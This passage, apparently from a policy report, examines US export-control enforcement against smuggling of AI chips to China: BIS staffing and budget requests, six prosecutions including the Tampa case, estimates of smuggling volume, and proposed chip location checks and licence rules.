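The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that 52 of the bureau's 585 funded posts, about 9 percent, were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. The vacancy rate does not show how many experienced agents have left, which matters because a new recruit cannot immediately take over a complicated smuggling case.

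Agents held about 150 of the 247 posts in 2024. Nearly 100 were left for analysts, officers abroad, support staff and a small office that enforces a law against foreign boycotts.

In June 2025 the 12 export control officers worked from Beijing, Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul, Frankfurt, Helsinki and Ottawa. None was based in Malaysia or Thailand, the declared destinations in several chip cases. BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in the most recent fiscal year covered by the document, slightly fewer than the 1,509 GAO counted for 2023. If the 12 officers made 88 percent of them, as officers did in fiscal 2025, each averaged about two a week, which leaves little time to power up servers and test them.

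### The request for 290 more agents

Commerce asked Congress for nearly $152 million to add 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*. That is about $485,000 per post, which is high but not far above the $408,000 BIS already spends per enforcement post. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that the same money would pay for the expansion abroad. The 40 extra overseas officers are probably among the 313 new posts, because those posts and the 57 analysts BIS also wants add up to the 370 new enforcement positions in Kessler's testimony.

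Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the agents would bring in more in fines than they cost. BIS calculates that each agent has generated an average of $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. But much of the total came from a few very large cases, including $1.19 billion from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and $300 million from the disk drive maker Seagate, and an agent who spends a year investigating a smuggler's shell company may collect nothing.

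Proposals in both chambers of Congress would increase BIS's budget, but neither has been enacted. The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a subcommittee bill from April, would give BIS the full $450 million. The full committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). In November the Republican leadership of the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is $179 million above the current level, enough to fund the whole enforcement increase if no other part of the bureau got more.

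Neither bill has become law. By late October, the House had passed three spending bills, but not the one that funds BIS (The Legal 500, *Beyond The Midterms*, 2026). The Senate had passed none by 24 November (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Temporary funding keeps most agencies near their fiscal 2026 budgets until 11 December. The White House budget office is preparing for an extension to 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026), so BIS may have to wait until spring to start most of the hiring.

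Congress may not fund the latest request in full, since it did not do so the year before. BIS asked for $303 million and 226 more enforcement posts for fiscal 2026. The House bill offered the full amount, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025), but the final law provided $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Enforcement got 52 more posts than in 2024, less than a quarter of the increase BIS had sought.

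### The Tampa case

Six chip-smuggling investigations have led to public charges since August 2025. Earlier sections cover five of them, and the sixth became public in November 2025, when agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California. The charges are allegations.

According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never bought or sold property. They allegedly used it to buy Nvidia GPUs and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Brian Raymond, who ran an electronics company in Alabama, is accused of supplying the chips. Jing Chen, who was in Florida on a student visa, is accused of joining the conspiracy. Prosecutors say the group received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

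The first two shipments, between October 2024 and January 2025, allegedly took 400 A100 GPUs to China. Agents stopped two more, which involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 H200s. If each supercomputer held eight GPUs, a common design, the stopped shipments had about as much computing power as the 400 older A100s. The Justice Department did not disclose what first led investigators to the company.

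### How long the cases took

The date of the first lead is public in only two of the six cases, so the table also gives the time from the first alleged order or export, whose date is known at least roughly in all six.

| Case | First known lead | First alleged order or export | First charges | Time from order or export to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Not public | October 2022 | August 2025 | About 34 months |
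| Operation Gatekeeper | Atlanta detention, February 2025; warehouse lead, 10 May 2025 | October 2024 | October 2025 | About 12 months |
| Tampa | Not public | October 2024 | November 2025 | About 13 months |
| Supermicro | Not public | 2024 | March 2026 | At least 14 months |
| Georgia | Anonymous email, early 2024 | October 2023 | March 2026 | About 29 months |
| Earthmade | Not public | 2023 | September 2026 | At least 32 months |

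In the Georgia case, about two years passed between the tip and the complaints. In Operation Gatekeeper, Fox signed the complaint against Yuan 202 days after agents learned of the pallets in New Jersey. But BIS had detained Hsu's boards in Atlanta before agents learned of the pallets, so the investigation took at least nine months to reach the complaint against Yuan.

The evidence probably explains the difference better than the agents' workload does. In New Jersey, agents had the goods, a cooperative logistics company and suspects who repeatedly incriminated themselves. In Georgia, the sale had fallen through, and the best public evidence was on a phone that officers did not get until February 2026. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay.

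| Case | Main public evidence | Alleged value | What happened to the goods | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Payments from China, messages on phones | Tens of millions of dollars | At least 20 shipments left the US | Probably one guilty plea and a sentence of a year and a day |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Undercover visits, group chats, relabelled GPUs | At least $160 million | Agents seized over $50 million in goods and cash; other chips had gone | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty |
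| Tampa | Wire transfers, allegedly fake contracts | $3.89 million in transfers | 400 GPUs had gone; agents stopped two shipments | Four people charged |
| Supermicro | Camera footage, false leases, dummy servers | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million worth had gone | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Georgia | Emails, a WhatsApp group | $170 million | Nothing shipped | Three people charged |
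| Earthmade | Emails, bank records | Over $300 million | The servers had gone | Lui pleaded not guilty |

In the two largest cases by value, Supermicro and Earthmade, investigators seem to have caught up with the alleged smugglers only after large numbers of servers had left. A conviction won't recover those servers, though it may deter others.

### Why the cases cannot show how much smuggling BIS catches

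The Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations in their statement on Megaspeed. These are probably the six cases in the tables, which also have 17 defendants (16 people and Hsu's company).

Estimating the share of smuggling that BIS catches also requires knowing how many schemes it missed. Six prosecutions could come from eight schemes or from 600. A rise in prosecutions could mean that agents are catching a larger share of smugglers or that there are more smugglers.

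Measuring the detection rate by value is also unreliable, because the Supermicro case accounts for about four-fifths of the money in the table. The apparent rate would have been far lower if that scheme had stayed hidden. Recent schemes are underrepresented too, since a smuggler who started in 2026 might not face charges until 2028.

BIS could privately estimate how many smuggling networks it has missed by comparing its files with the results of an independent search. Suppose journalists identified 20 networks through sellers in China, and BIS already had files on five of them. That would suggest that BIS knew about roughly a quarter of all networks, provided that the journalists were no more likely to find the networks BIS knew about than the others. BIS could also pick exported servers at random and check whether they are still at their declared sites, but officers usually choose sites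 because something looks suspicious.

### Epoch AI's estimate

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses public evidence to estimate, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers took computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. The number of chips is lower, between 211,000 and 1.09 million, because a newer B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

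Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the diversion cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered schemes. It assumed that investigators and journalists together detect about 25 percent of diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives the range as 10 to 60 percent.

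The assumed detection rate is the main reason the range is so wide. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent implies a total of about 160,000, while a rate of 10 percent implies 1.3 million. Epoch AI based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be quite different from those for chip smuggling.

The second estimate, the resale method, starts with the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For both methods, it ran simulations that drew random values from the assumed ranges. The diversion method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method 700,000.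 Epoch AI then blended the two sets of results.

The agreement between the two estimates is mildly reassuring, but they rely on some of the same chips and news reports. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion. Epoch AI's Megaspeed entry consists of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's inventory, which Nvidia later said it had found. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China.

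The six investigations cover about 153,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures for the charged cases plus roughly 8,500 GPUs for Earthmade, a number calculated from the price on Lui's purchase order. That is around half of Epoch AI's low estimate of the total, 23 percent of its median estimate and 10 percent of its high estimate. Treating any of these shares as the government's success rate would be circular, because Epoch AI had to assume a detection rate to produce the totals.

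The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. This does not independently confirm Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

Trade statistics are a better check on the scale of smuggling than prosecutions because they do not depend on anyone getting caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap could be due to smuggling or to differences in how the two countries classify servers or record their origin, and some of the machines may have been legal to sell. But the gap is larger than the alleged value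 of all six prosecutions combined, which makes it hard to believe that those cases account for most of the smuggling.

### The government's case that enforcement has grown

Kessler told Congress that penalties for export violations had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. He said BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 it had already doubled its 2025 total for administrative penalties. He also cited the Supermicro indictment, which his agents helped obtain.

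The penalty figures are a poor measure of action against chip smuggling. None of the three corporate settlements Kessler named (Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch) concerned AI chips. Comparing the figures with 2024 also makes them look better than comparing them with 2023, when the Seagate penalty alone was $300 million. Penalties against one or two large companies can determine whether a year looks strong or weak.

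The prosecutions are better evidence. Prosecutors brought charges in six investigations within 14 months, a real increase in a field that had its first conviction only in October 2025. Some increase was likely under any administration, since the controls began in 2022 and export cases take years. The Georgia tip and the Megaspeed inquiry date from 2024, before Trump returned to office. But his administration brought the charges, and BIS has more enforcement posts and more officers abroad than under President Biden.

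### What is holding enforcement back

The shortage of agents is the best-documented explanation. An agent with 23 cases cannot work steadily on all of them, and BIS said in its budget request that the workload keeps agents from addressing many potential violations, though it has an interest in saying so when it asks for money. BIS clearly needs more agents, but it is unclear how many, because GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and could not supply the analysis behind its staffing requests.

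Weak data systems probably limit enforcement too. The New York shipping firm in the Texas case had been leaving the ECCN blank on its filings for about two months before agents noticed, and ALX had named freight forwarders as final recipients. A computer could flag both patterns, although many honest shipments would look similar. GAO criticised the bureau's scattered databases, but it was examining how other departments review licence applications, not how agents find smugglers.

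BIS depends on foreign governments for access to sites abroad and on companies to report what they see. Reporting can also fail when a company's own executives are involved, as alleged in the Supermicro case. More agents in Texas or better American databases would not have revealed what was happening inside the rented warehouse in that case.

Decisions by senior officials most plausibly explain the delay over Megaspeed and the year-long gap in additions to the Entity List. Adding a company requires evidence and interagency agreement, but not hundreds of agents, and BIS did so within two weeks of the New York Times report. There is much less evidence that leaders held back ordinary smuggling cases, and the claim that they stopped 50 or 60 investigations still rests on one anonymous person.

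BIS could use its internal records to tell these explanations apart. For each lead, it could compare the dates when the lead arrived, an agent took it up, the agent first requested records and a supervisor approved each step.

| Possible main cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Too few agents | Leads of every kind wait a long time before anyone takes them up |
| Poor data systems | Warning signs were already in government databases months before the first tip |
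| Limited reach abroad | Cases stall while BIS waits for foreign visits or records |
| Reliance on companies | Suppliers had serious doubts long before BIS heard of them |
| Choices by leaders | Agents were ready to act, but approvals were slow or missing, especially in cases involving Nvidia's large customers |

The last pattern would need a comparison with similar cases that did not involve Nvidia, since a slow manager might delay all cases. Congress could obtain these dates without asking BIS to reveal its informants.

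### More agents and better data

If BIS hired all 290 agents and its caseload stayed at the 2025 level, each agent would have about eight cases, within the range for FBI and Homeland Security agents. But the caseload would soon grow, because more agents would investigate more leads. Agents would also need help from technical staff, who determine whether goods in enforcement cases needed a licence. BIS had 33 of these staff in 2025, about one for every five agents. The fiscal 2027 request includes 38 more engineers, who could also testify in criminal trials, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Prosecutors would also need more time for export cases.

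Better data tools would be cheaper and could help sooner. The bureau's 2025 budget request included only $3.5 million to begin modernising its computer systems, about the cost of seven of the proposed enforcement posts. Software that compared Nvidia's sales, server makers' deliveries and export filings could find missing machines before a whistleblower reported them. BIS would first need regular access to the companies' records, preferably with serial numbers.

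Some proposed remedies would add to agents' workload. The whistleblower bill that the Senate passed in May 2026 would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Without more staff, agents might meet that deadline by neglecting older cases.

### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). The bill accepts several tracking methods, including site inspections, sworn statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026).

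The choice of method matters because a signal is harder to fake than a signed statement or an audit. Smugglers already sign false statements, and the auditors in the Supermicro case allegedly counted dummies. A trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur could send a challenge that only a particular chip can answer, and time the reply. Data in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds, there and back, means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That would rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur.

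A smuggler could keep the chips offline or block the signal, but investigators would have a strong lead if a few thousand new GPUs never responded. A slow response is weaker evidence, because network delays can make a nearby chip seem distant. The check also cannot disable a chip in China. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, wants a later law to require processors to verify a licence before they operate.

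In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it has told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it introduced in December 2025, can detect which country a chip is in. This weakens the claim that location checks are technically impossible, although a tool for cooperative customers is easier to build than one that smugglers cannot defeat.

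The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but the administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version, with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the defence bill and the president has to sign it, but the chances are good because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Even then, BIS would need agents to follow up the alerts.

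### The new licence rule for Southeast Asia and Brazil

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may help prosecutors sooner. All six charged cases involved Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand as a real or claimed stop for the chips. Under the old rules, prosecutors had to show that the exporter knew the servers would go on to China. Most shipments to those three countries, and to Indonesia and Brazil, now need a licence, so an unlicensed delivery to Kuala Lumpur can be a violation even if nobody can trace the servers any further. Prosecutors must still prove wilfulness in a criminal case, but they can do so without showing that the exporter knew of a buyer in China.

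An exporter that applies for a licence also has to identify the buyer before the goods leave, which gives BIS time to visit the site. The rule also covers remote access, requiring licences for some chip sales when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million on BIS's total processing performance measure, or roughly 760 H100s.

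These benefits depend on staff who can examine the applications. According to GAO, the number of posts in the licensing division barely changed between 2013 and 2024, while the applications it processed rose by about half between 2013 and 2023. The scattered databases that GAO criticised will be a bigger problem if reviewers in other departments have to assess hundreds of unfamiliar data centre companies. BIS will have to enforce the rule, though MeriTalk reported BIS as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it.

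Smugglers could also avoid the rule by naming a buyer in a country it does not cover, or by claiming that the servers will stay in the United States, as Hsu did with his first order. The rule exempts shipments to the five countries for companies with American headquarters or parents, if they meet reporting requirements. BIS will need to check who really controls those companies, since a smuggler could set up an American parent as a front.
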